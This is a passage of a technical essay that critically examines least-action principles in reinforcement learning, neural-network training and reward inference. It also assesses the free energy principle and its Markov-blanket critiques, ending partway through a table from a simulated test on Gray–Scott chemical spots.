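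Jin, Lin and Li (2020), in *Learning Principle of Least Action with Reinforcement Learning*, applied a method of this kind to light. They based the reward on the action, ran the learner in materials with different refractive indices, and found that it could recover the path of least time given by Fermat's principle. The experiment demonstrates well that the mapping works in practice. It doesn't suggest that light learns, because a ray bends correctly the first time, whereas the program needed repeated attempts and a reward written by the researchers.

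The most important difference is probably that an engineer chooses the reward and could have chosen another. *An algorithm for discovering Lagrangians automatically from data* (2015) describes each physical system as having its own cost function, which physicists find partly by trial and error and which the paper's algorithm infers from observed motion. If a planet departs from the predicted path, physicists conclude that they have the wrong Lagrangian or have missed a force. But if a robot departs from the path with the most reward, the engineer can keep the reward and go on training the robot, because the reward is a standard for behaviour as well as a description of it.

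### Learning as a particle with friction

The mapping concerns how to act, given a reward. A more ambitious proposal is that learning itself follows a least-action law, with a neural network's weights (its adjustable numbers) treated as moving particles.

Betti and Gori (2016), in *The principle of least cognitive action*, give each weight w a kinetic energy that depends on how fast it changes, and use the network's error as the potential energy V(w). In their simplest case, they multiply kinetic minus potential energy by a growing factor e^(ct), as in the Lagrangian for the damped spring. For a weight of unit mass, the Euler–Lagrange equation is

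ẅ + cẇ + V′(w) = 0.

This is the equation of a damped particle, and Betti and Gori describe learning as a process that dissipates energy.

Unlike physicists, Betti and Gori want the action to be minimised as well as stationary. The natural choice would be to minimise the sum of the two terms, because a good learner should have little error and shouldn't change its weights wildly. But replacing the minus sign with a plus reverses the force, giving ẅ + cẇ − V′(w) = 0, and a weight that follows this equation forward in time is pushed towards higher error. Betti and Gori avoid this by letting the kinetic energy also depend on second derivatives of the weights. Stable learning then requires the plus sign. They concede that their equations still only find stationary points, so the action may not reach its minimum.

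The derivation also fixes the weights at the beginning and the end, but a learner doesn't know its final weights or the examples it has yet to see. Betti and Gori therefore specify only how the weights start out, and concentrate on stable cases in which the effect of the starting state fades. They cite experimental evidence that in a repeating environment, learning from examples as they arrive comes close to the solution for the whole period.

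Ordinary gradient learning then follows from a further approximation. In the damped equation, each training example gives the weight a sudden kick proportional to the slope of the error. After time t, the kick has moved the weight by (1 − e^(−ct))/c times that slope. If c is 10 per second and the examples are a second apart, the movement is almost complete before the next example, and the rule is gradient descent with a step size of 0.1. If c is 1 per second, only 63% of the movement is complete, and the weight is still moving from earlier kicks when the next one arrives. Betti and Gori ignore this remaining movement to get the standard rule.

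Unsurprisingly, a rule that uses the slope of the error can approximate an equation containing that slope. The theory also prescribes a step size that depends on the time between examples, which is more interesting because an experimenter can test it. Experiments could show whether this step size trains networks better than the ones engineers already use, but better training would not establish that every learner obeys the law.

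### Does Adam follow from least action?

Guo and Schölkopf offer three derivations to support their postulate that learning obeys least action. One starts from Fermat's principle and replaces travel time with the number of observations needed to reach a given error. For linear regression with p coefficients and noise of variance σ², they show that n well-chosen observations reduce the expected squared error to σ²(1 + p/n). With 10 coefficients, 10 observations give 2σ² and 20 give 1.5σ². Adding one observation at a time can't keep the data optimal throughout, so the experimenter has to plan in blocks of 10. This is a real minimum, and Guo and Schölkopf identify it as a special case of a known criterion in the design of experiments. But it is a method for choosing data efficiently, and learners that receive bad data still learn from it slowly.

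Their derivation of Bellman's equation uses the multiplier method described above, in discrete steps. They call it textbook control theory and claim no novelty for it. They say it doesn't produce a Lagrangian for learning, because the reward takes the Lagrangian's place. The "max" in Bellman's equation comes from the engineer's choice to maximise reward. Stationarity alone doesn't supply it, because the derivative of the reward is zero at the worst action as well as the best.

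The claim about Adam is the most original. Adam is a popular algorithm for training neural networks. It keeps a running average of the gradient for each parameter and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, so parameters with large gradients don't take huge steps. Guo and Schölkopf propose the Lagrangian

L = (1/2P) ∇ℓᵀF⁻¹∇ℓ − ℓ.

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the data, and ∇ℓ is its gradient with respect to the P parameters. F is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish between nearby parameter values. They treat the first term as kinetic energy and the second as potential energy.

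The Euler–Lagrange equation for this Lagrangian reduces to −1 = −1, as a one-parameter example shows. Suppose the model is a bell curve with variance 1 and unknown mean θ. For an observation x, the log-likelihood is −½(x − θ)² plus a constant, its slope is x − θ, and F is 1. The left side of the equation, ∂L/∂ℓ, is −1, and the right side, the derivative of x − θ with respect to θ, is also −1. The equation therefore holds at every value of θ, including 100 when the data average 3. It also doesn't involve time, so it can't determine how θ should change during training. In the general case, Guo and Schölkopf reach −1 = −1 by assuming that the average gradient is already zero, and conclude that the solution is the maximum-likelihood estimate.

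The update rule comes from a different step. They set the postulated kinetic term equal to the kinetic energy of a particle, ½mθ̇ᵀθ̇, with a mass of 1/P, and read off

θ̇ = F^(−1/2) ∇ℓ.

This resembles Adam's division by the root of the squared gradient. But equating two squared quantities determines only the speed. With one parameter, θ̇ could be plus or minus the slope divided by √F, so the match holds whether the program improves the fit or worsens it. With many parameters, θ̇ could point in almost any direction. A particle with that kinetic energy would also obey an equation for its acceleration, whereas the rule sets its velocity.

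So the Adam-like rule follows from identifying two kinetic terms and then choosing a direction, not from the Euler–Lagrange equation. That equation contains no update rule, so it can't imply that one rule is better than another. This undermines Guo and Schölkopf's suggestion that the theory predicts the inefficiency of plain stochastic gradient descent. Dividing by √F may still be a good idea, but its success would be evidence for the algorithm rather than for least action. Guo and Schölkopf leave experimental tests to later work.

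### A reward function for gravity

If reward can play the part of a Lagrangian, it should be possible to start from a law of physics and infer a reward. Moreno-Bote (2026), in *The Reward Function and the Least Cost Principle for Gravitation*, does this, asking which features a designed universe would have been built to promote. In his least cost principle, the control is the acceleration, and particles minimise

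∫ e^(−ρt) [ ½mẍ² − R(x, ẋ) ] dt.

The first term penalises acceleration, and R is the unknown reward. The starting position and velocity are fixed and the end is free. If R is zero, the optimal motion is a straight line at constant speed. Moreno-Bote derives the squared form of the penalty from symmetry requirements, one of which is that forces between the particles change the penalty by the same amount in every uniformly accelerated frame. He then uses Bellman's equation in reverse to find an R for which Newton's law is optimal.

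For two masses a distance d apart, the part of the reward that depends on their relative motion works out as

(Gm₁m₂/d³)(v_⊥² − 2v_r²),

where v_r is their relative speed along the line between them and v_⊥ is their relative speed across it. The reward is higher for circling than for moving straight together or apart. Moreno-Bote concludes that gravity promotes relative motion and near-circular orbits, two features that he thinks help complexity to emerge. In simulations, he changes the force slightly from an inverse-square law and finds that the cost goes up.

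It had to go up, as Moreno-Bote's own appendix proves. For any force F, his reward makes the total cost equal to a number fixed by the starting conditions plus

∫ e^(−ρt) (mẍ − F)²/2m dt.

This integral penalises departures from Newton's law, mẍ = F. It is zero when the particles obey the law with that force and positive otherwise. If F is replaced with an inverse-cube force, the different orbits that force produces become optimal. The construction therefore can't explain why gravity follows an inverse-square law.

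The "promoted" features also differ between forces. For two electric charges of the same sign, Moreno-Bote finds that the preferences reverse, and the reward favours movement along the line between the charges and little relative motion. A stone dropped straight down obeys gravity just as the Moon does, but its motion earns a negative reward under the formula above.

He acknowledges that the reward isn't unique, because the method allows added terms built from an arbitrary function of position. He argues that the terms involving squared velocities are fundamental because these additions can't remove them. That is correct once the acceleration penalty is fixed, but many different rewards remain possible. For a 1 kg ball falling under constant gravity g, with x as its height, one choice of the function gives a reward of −½g² − ρgẋ, which is higher when the ball moves down faster. Another gives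 −½g² − ρ²gx, which is higher when the ball is lower. Both make the same fall optimal, so reading nature's preferences from the reward would suggest a preference for downward speed in one case and for low positions in the other.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

The two rewards for the falling ball are an example of reward shaping. Each state s gets a number Φ(s), called a potential, and Φ(s′) − Φ(s) is added to the agent's reward each time it moves from s to s′. Over a whole route, every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the total changes only by Φ(end) − Φ(start). In the grid, every route starts at A and ends at I, so shaping changes all six totals by the same amount. With discounting, the added reward must be γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor, for the intermediate potentials to cancel.

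Mechanics has the same freedom. Adding the total time derivative of a function G(x, t) to the Lagrangian leaves the motion unchanged, because it changes the action only by an endpoint term, like those that Pauwels and colleagues can add to a cost function.

Shaping can make learning much easier without changing the best policy. If Φ is the value function of the grid, the shaped reward for going from A to D is −3 − 4 + 7 = 0, and the shaped reward for going from A to B is −1 − 7 + 7 = −1. At every square, the best move now earns 0 and any worse move earns less, so a traveller who looks only one step ahead takes the best route. An engineer who knew the value function wouldn't need to train anything, but a rough guess at it can also make learning easier.

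A constant reward is the extreme case. If every move in the grid earns −1, every policy is optimal because all routes have the same length and earn −4. In a maze with routes of different lengths, the same reward per move would favour the shorter ones. When the length is fixed, a constant reward fits any behaviour, just as a cost of zero everywhere fits any recorded movements.

Ruling out constants and shaping still doesn't always identify the reward. In an example from Pauwels and colleagues, an agent moves along a line to a fixed target at a speed u of at most 1, and incurs a penalty of 1 + ½αu² per unit of time. The 1 penalises taking longer, and α sets how heavily speed is penalised. If α is 8, the best speed is 0.5, and an observer who sees that speed can work out α. But for every α from 0 to 2, full speed is best, so an observer who sees full speed can't tell whether speed is penalised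 at all.

The limits on what an agent can do therefore affect what we can infer from its behaviour. Pauwels and colleagues note that if only one movement is possible, every cost function fits. Watching the agent from more starting points can rule out some cost functions, but it wouldn't in this example, because the agent would go at full speed from all of them. Raising the speed limit to 2 would help, because an agent with α = 2 would still move at speed 1, while one with α = 0 would move at 2.

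## How does the free energy principle get from physics to inference?

Variational free energy is a score for beliefs about what caused an observation. Write o for the observation, s for its hidden cause, and q(s) for the probability that an observer currently gives to each cause. The probabilities of causes and observations come from the observer's generative model, p. The variational free energy is then

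F = D(q(s)‖p(s|o)) − ln p(o).

The first term is the KL divergence between the observer's beliefs and the beliefs that follow from the model by Bayes' rule. The second term is the surprisal of the observation. Because a KL divergence is never negative, F is never lower than the surprisal.

Suppose someone hears a rustle in a hedge. In their model, the hedge contains either a cat or a bird, with equal probability, and a cat rustles with probability 0.8 and a bird with probability 0.2. The probability of a rustle is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so its surprisal is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The correct beliefs after hearing it are 0.8 for the cat and 0.2 for the bird. If the listener still gives each animal 0.5, the divergence is 0.223 and F is 0.693 + 0.223 = 0.916. As their belief in the cat rises to 0.8, F falls to 0.693. If they then become certain of the cat, F rises to 0.916 again.

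The listener can calculate F without knowing the correct beliefs, because the formula rearranges to

F = −Σ q(s) ln p(s, o) + Σ q(s) ln q(s).

The model gives a probability of 0.4 to "cat and rustle" and 0.1 to "bird and rustle". With even beliefs, the first term is 1.609 and the second is −0.693, which again makes 0.916. This saves no work with two causes, but with 30 yes-or-no causes, finding p(o) directly requires adding up about a billion combinations. A program that keeps its beliefs in a simple form can often lower F without doing so. In *The free energy principle for action and perception*, Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017) describe the core hypothesis as the claim that the brain makes approximate inferences in a similar way.

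The rearranged formula is an average "energy" minus an entropy, like thermodynamic free energy at a temperature of 1. But the energy here is the negative logarithm of a probability, and the entropy is the uncertainty of the observer's beliefs. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* warns that lowering variational free energy raises the entropy of the beliefs and usually lowers the entropy of the internal states that encode them. Buckley and colleagues add that nobody can measure variational free energy directly, because its value depends on which probabilities a researcher assumes the brain's activity encodes.

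### Changing beliefs or changing the observation

Perception lowers F by changing beliefs, but it can't take F below the surprisal of the observation. Action can lower the surprisal itself by bringing about a more probable observation. Action wouldn't help the listener at the hedge, since silence also has a probability of 0.5.

It does help in a room that is too warm. Suppose a person's model expects the room to be at 20 degrees and treats the signal from the skin as a noisy measure of the room's temperature, with a variance of 1 for each. If the skin signals 26 degrees and the person believes the temperature is m, then apart from a constant,

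F = ½(26 − m)² + ½(m − 20)².

A belief of 20 degrees gives an F of 18, and the best compromise, 23 degrees, gives 9. To lower F further, the person has to open a window. F reaches 0 once the skin signals 20 degrees and the belief matches it.

Buckley and colleagues show that, if the probabilities follow bell curves, F is generally a sum of squared prediction errors, each weighted by how reliable the prediction or signal is. In active inference, the account of behaviour built on this idea, agents act to make their predictions come true. They also need to know how their actions will change their sensations.

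The person could equally have lowered F by learning to expect 26 degrees. They have to act instead only if something keeps the expectation at 20, in which case the expectation works as a desire. Buckley and colleagues say that the theory implicitly assumes such expectations help the organism survive, perhaps because it evolved to have them. Minimising F therefore explains how the person reaches 20 degrees, but something outside the formula sets that target.

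### From a theory of the brain to every "thing"

Hermann von Helmholtz, who introduced thermodynamic free energy in the nineteenth century, also proposed that perception works out the probable causes of sensations. In the 1990s Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues trained neural networks called Helmholtz machines by lowering a function much like F. Friston and colleagues applied the idea to the whole brain in 2006, and Friston later presented it as a unified theory of perception, action and learning. Buckley and colleagues quote his claim that it gives a "mathematical specification of 'what' the brain is doing".

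The argument in this period began with survival. A fish that spends long out of water dies, so living fish are almost always in water, and being out of water has high surprisal for a fish. An organism can't calculate surprisal directly, so it lowers F, which it can calculate from its sensations and its model. This is a substantial hypothesis, because a brain could have worked in some other way. Under this hypothesis, the brain encodes both a generative model and a set of current beliefs, and neural activity changes in the direction that lowers F.

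In 2013 Friston extended the principle to living things in general. In *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, Friston (2019) attempted a theory of every "thing", in what he called "a tongue in cheek way". On this account, a thing is anything with a Markov blanket, a set of boundary states that, once known, make its inside and outside statistically independent. Things contain smaller things, each with its own blanket. Friston's example goes from planets down through a city and its commuters to their brains, neurons and molecules.

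*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* reverses the earlier argument. It asks what things must do if they exist, whereas biologists often ask what things must do in order to exist. On the earlier view, an organism that failed to keep its free energy low would probably die. Such failure is impossible on the later view, because anything that fits the definition of a thing will look as if it lowers free energy.

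In *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, a doctoral thesis that Friston co-supervised, Da Costa (2023) recalls first working on the free energy principle when it was still "a physicist's intuition" without rigorous foundations. Much of the later literature is an attempt to provide those foundations.

### The derivation, with three beads

The general derivation is easier to follow with a simple system. Three beads sit in a row in thick syrup, and identical springs connect each bead to the next and the two end beads to fixed walls. The left bead is the outside, the middle bead is the blanket and the right bead is the inside, and η, b and μ are their displacements from their resting points. A numerical example in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (Da Costa, Friston and colleagues, 2021) describes these beads exactly if we reverse the sign of b.

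The derivation begins by assuming that the system is a random dynamical system. Its state x changes at a rate ẋ = f(x) + ω, where f is a fixed rule called the flow and ω is random noise. In suitable units, the beads follow

η̇ = b − 2η + noise
ḃ = η + μ − 2b + noise
μ̇ = b − 2μ + noise.

Most versions of the free energy principle assume white noise, whose value at any moment is independent of its earlier values. Da Costa calls this a reasonable model for molecules but not for complex biological systems, where the noise usually comes from other processes that have their own patterns.

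The original route also assumes a steady state, meaning that the probability of each arrangement has stopped changing. For the beads, the surprisal of an arrangement is then η² + b² + μ² − ηb − bμ, plus a constant. A theorem then splits the steady-state flow, apart from a correction term, into a part that runs downhill on the surprisal and a part that circulates at constant surprisal. The beads have only the downhill part. For the inside bead, the slope of the surprisal is 2μ − b, and the flow is the negative of this slope, b − 2μ.

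In the steady state, the beads' average surprisal stays 1.5 nats above its minimum instead of falling over time, because noise pushes the beads toward higher surprisal as often as the springs pull them back. The probabilities that define surprisal come from the flow itself, so the arrangements with low surprisal are just the ones the beads are in most often. The claim that the beads avoid surprising arrangements is therefore true by definition.

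The free energy principle also assumes that a system has a Markov blanket or, if the principle covers only "things", defines a thing as having one. The two end beads have a correlation of 1/3 because both tend to follow the middle one. Once we know where the middle bead is, the remaining correlation is zero, so the middle bead is a Markov blanket between them. For a cell, the blanket might be the membrane and the filaments beneath it. To model action, theorists divide the blanket into sensory states, which the inside doesn't directly influence, and active states, which the outside doesn't directly influence.

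The next step connects the most likely inside state to the most likely outside state. If the middle bead is at 2, each end bead is at 1 on average, and if it is at −4, each is at −2. The inside and outside beads therefore always have the same average position. Da Costa and colleagues prove when a map like this exists for any system whose steady state is a bell curve. The condition is that any two blanket states that give the same average inside state must also give the same average outside state.

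This condition can fail. Suppose the blanket consists of two sensors, the inside responds only to the sum of their readings, and the outside is related to the difference. Readings of (1, 0) and (0, 1) then produce the same average inside state but correspond to different outside states, so no map from the average inside state can recover the outside state. Da Costa and colleagues show such a failure in a simulation, but assume for the rest of the paper that the map exists. This assumption has some justification, because the condition holds with probability 1 if the couplings between inside and blanket are random and the blanket has no more dimensions than the inside.

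Even when the map exists, it connects only averages. With the middle bead at 2, the inside bead fluctuates around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so its position at any one moment is a poor guide to the outside bead.

Only the last step introduces inference, and that step is an interpretation. When the middle bead is at 2, the possible positions of the outside bead form a bell curve with mean 1 and variance ½. The inside bead's average position identifies this curve, so we can call the curve the inside bead's "belief" about the outside bead. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* defines this belief "stipulatively". *On Bayesian Mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2022) explains that "belief" in this literature means a probability distribution, not something a person might assert.

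The beads are symmetrical, so the outside bead has equally good beliefs about the inside one. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* acknowledges that this symmetry holds for things in general. It also limits the simplest form of the principle to systems with more internal than sensory states, which rules out anything as small as three beads. But a system can have that many internal states without being alive or thinking.

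### Is it really inference?

Because the belief is correct by definition, the divergence term in F is zero, and F equals the surprisal. The theorem about gradient descent on surprisal therefore also describes gradient descent on free energy. In the hedge example, all the inference took place in the divergence term, which fell from 0.223 to 0 as the listener worked out what had made the noise, but in the derivation that term is always zero.

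*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* acknowledges this difference and considers whether the talk of inference is "just teleological window-dressing". Its reply draws on Bayesian filters, which engineers use to track moving objects from noisy signals such as radar. The paper assumes smooth noise and describes each part of the system by its position, velocity, acceleration and so on. The equation for the most likely inside path then has the same form as the equation for a general kind of Bayesian filter.

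This is a better argument than relabelling, since filters do track things. But it still relies on treating the internal states as the averages of the external ones, which is the interpretation in question. The equations are exact only when the flow is linear. Otherwise they are approximate and hold only over short times. To show that a particular brain is filtering, a researcher would need to find out what its activity encodes, as Buckley and colleagues' remark about measurement implies.

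### The path version

In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) drop the steady-state assumption and work with the probabilities of whole paths. This makes the blanket easier to justify. It is a theorem that if no part of the flow depends on both inside and outside, and the noise in each part is independent, then the inside and outside paths are independent once we know the blanket's path and the starting states. Deriving a blanket in the steady state from the same sparse connections requires extra conditions, and Da Costa describes the general claim as a conjecture with only partial proofs.

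The "action" in this version comes from multiplying probabilities. Consider a single variable x. In a short time dt, the flow moves it by f dt, and the noise adds a random amount with variance 2Γdt, where Γ measures the strength of the noise. The negative logarithm of the probability of a step Δx is, apart from a constant, (Δx − f dt)²/(4Γdt). Probabilities of successive steps multiply, so their logarithms add, and the whole path has the action

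A = ∫ (ẋ − f)²/(4Γ) dt.

Physicists call the quantity inside the integral the Onsager–Machlup Lagrangian. It measures how far the noise has pushed the system away from its flow.

Suppose a bead on a spring starts at x = 1, with f = −x and Γ = ½. If it follows the flow back towards 0, its action is 0. If it stays at 1 for one unit of time, the noise has to cancel the flow, and the action is 0.5. Staying there for ten units gives an action of 5, so that path is about 150 times less probable than following the flow.

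These actions have no units. If x is in metres and time is in seconds, Γ is in square metres per second, and the units cancel. Friston writes part of the Lagrangian with Planck's constant ħ, which has the units of mechanical action (joule-seconds), but he multiplies by ħ in one line and divides by it in another, so it doesn't affect the probability of a path.

For a real bead in syrup, Γ equals the thermal energy divided by the drag, so the action is a ratio of two energies. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Kringelbach and colleagues, 2025) explains why this kind of link to energy fails for large-scale brain recordings. Researchers can measure how different a recording looks when played backwards. In a microscopic system this difference is related to the heat given off, but in a brain scan it doesn't correspond to heat or energy use. A small action therefore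 doesn't imply that a brain path uses little energy.

### Most probable by definition

The action above is a sum of squares, so it has a true minimum, unlike many actions in mechanics. The minimum is at ẋ = f, where the noise is zero throughout. This location depends on leaving out a term of the full Lagrangian, half the slope of the flow (½f′), which makes paths more probable where the flow converges. With this term, the most probable path has an acceleration of ff′ + Γf″, compared with ff′ for a path that follows the flow. The two agree if the flow is linear or the noise is vanishingly small, and *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* gives essentially these two conditions for dropping the term.

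But the minimum is at ẋ = f because f is in the formula. If we replace f with −f, the bead moves away from 0 instead of towards it, and that path now has the least action. Moreno-Bote's reward for gravity worked the same way, with a squared penalty for departing from whichever force he put in. In this sense, saying that a system follows its path of least action means that it would follow its flow if there were no noise.

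Friston and colleagues suggest that we can read paths of least action as a system's "preferred trajectories". A cup of hot coffee would then have a preferred trajectory too, which is to cool to room temperature. The steady-state version at least concerned systems that stay roughly the same over time, whereas the path version applies equally to systems that are approaching equilibrium with their surroundings.

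A noisy system also does not usually take its most probable path. Each small step adds ½ to the action on average, so after 1,000 steps a typical path has an action of about 500, while the most probable path has an action of 0. The typical paths are jagged and individually far less probable, but there are vastly more of them.

*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* deals with this by restricting the claim to "precise particles", whose noise is negligible, and counts people among them. Individual neurons are noisy, but the paper argues that the noise averages out over thousands of them. Averaging over 10,000 neurons reduces independent noise a hundredfold, though shared noise would remain. The internal and active states of precise particles always follow the path of least action, and the paper rewrites the action of a whole plan as a score called expected free energy.

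A large stone is also a precise particle, so Friston and colleagues add definitions to distinguish people from stones. They call a particle "active" if it has active states and "inert" if it doesn't. In a "strange" particle, the active states don't directly influence the internal states, so the particle has to infer its own actions from what it senses. They suggest that strange particles may be the right description of sentient behaviour. Like Goertzel's goals, these distinctions pick out minds but don't come from least action.

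### Why compare it with least action?

Ramstead and colleagues compare the free energy principle with physics by distinguishing three levels of theory. Dynamics describes how something moves, as Kepler did when he found that planets travel in ellipses. Mechanics explains the motion, as Newton's laws do. A principle, such as stationary action, is a compact statement from which physicists can derive the mechanics. They place the free energy principle at this third level and derive from it "Bayesian mechanics", a set of equations for systems that look as if they hold beliefs. They call the principle a modelling method, "not a metaphysical statement about what things 'really are'".

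Ramstead and colleagues' explanation of least action is less reliable. They say the principle reflects the tendency of systems to use no more energy than a motion needs, and that the difference between kinetic and potential energy adds up to zero along the real path. The thrown ball fits neither claim, because it has more energy than a ball left on the ground and its action isn't zero. They do, though, describe the talk of energy use as a fiction that makes the principle more intuitive. Their comparison doesn't depend on that fiction, because it concerns the role a principle plays in a theory.

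Friston's own case relies more on shared mathematics. His 2019 monograph starts from a flow with random noise and derives versions of quantum, statistical and classical mechanics as special cases, then adds Bayesian mechanics for things whose internal states matter to their behaviour. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* says that the principle differs from the rest of physics only in its attention to how a thing's inside couples to its outside. A footnote credits Beren Millidge, a co-author of *On Bayesian Mechanics*, with suggesting what may be a better analogy, Noether's theorem, by which every continuous symmetry of the action has a corresponding conserved quantity, such as energy. I think this analogy is more accurate because the theorem, like the free energy principle, states what follows if a system meets a condition, and physicists still have to find out which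 systems meet it.

The comparison with least action is fair as a description of method, but the inputs a modeller has to supply for the free energy principle carry over less well to new cases. A physicist who has measured gravity with one ball can use the same Lagrangian, with a different mass, for a stone or a cannon shell. But a neuroscientist who has worked out the flow or generative model for one part of a mouse's brain can't get the model for a crow's brain from the free energy principle.

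## Do real systems meet the free energy principle's conditions?

The three beads in syrup have a Markov blanket because each spring pulls equally hard on the two beads it connects. Suppose the middle bead still pulls on the end beads but they no longer pull on it. Ordinary springs can't do this, but one-way influences are common in living things. The equation for the middle bead becomes ḃ = −2b + noise, and the other two equations stay the same. The correlation between the end beads is now 1/9, and knowing where the middle bead is lowers it only to 1/17, not to the zero that a Markov blanket requires.

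The remaining correlation arises because the middle bead's earlier positions affected both end beads and can't be fully recovered from its present position. The end beads don't influence each other directly, so they are independent given the middle bead's whole path and their own starting positions. But the steady-state version of the free energy principle defines the blanket in terms of present states, and this system has no such blanket.

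In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) proved that neither of two definitions of a Markov blanket implies the other. Friston's 2013 definition was based on which states influence which others. Later papers instead required the inside and outside to be statistically independent in the steady state, given the blanket. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai constructed systems that meet each definition but not the other. In one four-variable example, the inside and outside don't directly influence each other, but they still have a correlation of about 0.15 once the blanket is known.

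Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, found that even weakly coupled linear systems, which are among the simplest noisy systems, don't generally have steady-state blankets. Such a system has one only if its couplings are sparse in a particular way.

Supporters accepted much of this. *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (Sakthivadivel, 2022) called the derivations "largely correct" and agreed that the steady-state version is unsuitable for certain simple systems, but conjectured that the path version would restore the principle's explanatory power. *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (Ramstead and Sakthivadivel, 2022) conceded an ambiguity in earlier equations, but argued that the critics had misread how surprisal and free energy are related. Da Costa now regards a blanket over paths as the proper definition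 of a boundary.

Moving to paths solves the problem of the one-way beads, but it makes blankets very easy to find. Any region whose parts interact only with their neighbours has one, including an arbitrary cubic centimetre of seawater, so having a blanket does little to distinguish an organism from its surroundings.

### From a blanket to a belief

Biehl and colleagues also found gaps in the argument from a blanket to inference. In a 2013 paper, Friston claimed that each inside state encodes a belief about the outside, and that the system's flow runs downhill on free energy. The flow already ran downhill on surprisal alone, so Friston reasoned that the other term in free energy, the divergence between the encoded belief and the correct one, must have zero slope. He concluded that the divergence was at its minimum and the belief was correct.

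But a slope of zero everywhere means only that the divergence is constant, not that it is small. A thermometer that always reads 5 degrees too high also has a constant error. Biehl and colleagues proved that the divergence can be arbitrarily large. They also gave examples in which no suitable belief exists if the belief may depend only on the inside state.

Later versions attach the belief to the average or most likely inside state for each blanket state. Biehl and colleagues say that their proofs don't apply to these versions, which they consider a different theory. They also question why we should say that the inside holds the belief in these versions. The most likely inside state depends only on the blanket, so anyone who wants to know about the outside can do at least as well by looking at the blanket. With the original beads, the middle bead's position gives the best available estimate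 of the outside bead's position, and the inside bead adds nothing to it.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, replied that some of the criticisms "are correct and none confound the FEP". They admitted that early papers had not said that the principle applies only when a blanket arises from sparse coupling, and that Friston's 2019 monograph contained at least one technical error. They then restricted the principle to systems that meet both definitions of a blanket and lack certain circulating flows between inside and outside. They treated the unbounded divergence as a reminder that inference may be approximate. Inference may indeed be approximate, but an approximation with no limit on its error could be arbitrarily bad.

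One simple case that satisfies the restrictions is a chain in which the outside interacts with the sensory states, these interact with the active states, and only the active states interact with the inside. Friston and colleagues suggest that a bacterium may be like this. Biehl and colleagues question whether "sensory" is the right word here. In an animal built this way, signals from the eyes could reach the brain only through the muscles. Friston and colleagues also describe a less restrictive form for brains, in which sensory states affect the inside directly.

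These objections apply to the claim that physics guarantees free-energy-minimising agents wherever there is a boundary. As Biehl and colleagues point out, the objections do not affect models that assume such an agent from the start. Neuroscientists can still write down and test these models.

### Who draws the boundary?

Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a tool for reasoning with statistical models. In a model where flu causes both fever and coughing, once a doctor knows whether a patient has flu, the fever provides no further information about the cough. Flu is then a Markov blanket between the two symptoms, but it isn't a physical boundary between them. Bruineberg and colleagues argued in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022) that writers on the free energy principle confuse this statistical boundary with a physical one that controls what can influence what.

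Raja and colleagues objected in *The Markov Blanket Trick* (2021) that a theorist can choose a system's blanket after seeing how the system behaves. Almost any system can then be redescribed as making inferences, so the claim that it does is hard to refute. To answer this objection, a researcher would have to pick an organism-like system, specify its boundary in advance, and check whether that boundary separates inside from outside.

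### A test on chemical spots

Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, did this with a simulated chemical reaction. In the Gray–Scott model, one chemical, V, turns another, U, into more V. Both diffuse, and fresh U flows in. Pearson showed in 1993 that V can form spots that grow and divide. Crowded spots compete for U, and some die. The spots are good candidates for having blankets because Friston had argued that short-range coupling should produce them, and diffusion is short-range.

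Pearson's program located every spot in each sampled frame and recorded the average concentration of V in the spot's core (the inside) and in a ring just beyond its edge (the outside). For the blanket, Pearson chose the net flow of U and V across the edge. One long run provided 96,315 spot instances, each being one spot in one frame. Three further sets of 500 to 1,000 runs provided about 1.4 million more.

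Two of the conditions that Pearson took from Friston's work held up fairly well. The first is that the boundary should change slowly. A typical spot moved only about 3% of its radius in the time the chemistry takes to settle, but the flows across the edge didn't change more slowly than the outside did, so a strict version of this condition remains undecided. The second is that incoming and outgoing influences should differ. U flowed in and V flowed out in every instance, but Pearson gives this little weight because the program identifies spots as places with plenty of V and little U.

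The main condition is that inside and outside should be independent once the blanket is known. In the long run, their correlation was −0.24 before accounting for the flows and −0.19 afterwards. The variance they share, which is the square of the correlation, fell from about 5.8% to 3.6%. Across all the sets of runs, the flows removed 38–40% of the shared variance, whereas a blanket should remove nearly all of it.

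Correlation can miss nonlinear relationships, so Pearson also estimated the mutual information between inside and outside, which is zero only if they are independent. Conditioning on the flows, the supposed blanket, made inside and outside more dependent on each other, raising their mutual information from 0.075 to 0.130 nats. For normally distributed variables, this would be like a correlation rising from about 0.37 to 0.48.

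This is because the flow is a common effect of two causes, which statisticians call a collider. Suppose the concentration is 3 or 4 inside and 1 or 2 outside, and that the two are independent. The flow depends on the difference between them. If we learn that the difference is 2, the concentrations must be 3 and 1 or 4 and 2, so we can work out the outside value from the inside value. Diffusion across the edge of a spot depends on such a difference.

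Pearson checked this explanation by conditioning on the concentrations of U and V at the edge instead of the flows. One side could affect the other through these concentrations. Conditioning on them lowered the dependence to 0.061 nats, which fits the collider explanation but is a drop of only about a fifth from the original dependence.

A thicker boundary did work. Pearson took a band of the field around a spot (typical radius about 21 pixels), summarised the concentrations in it, and measured the dependence between the spot's core and a ring beyond the band. As a control, the program repeated the measurement on disks of the same size where there was no spot.

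| Width of band | 0 pixels (flows only) | 8 pixels | 16 pixels | 24 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence for spots (nats) | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Dependence for empty disks (nats) | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

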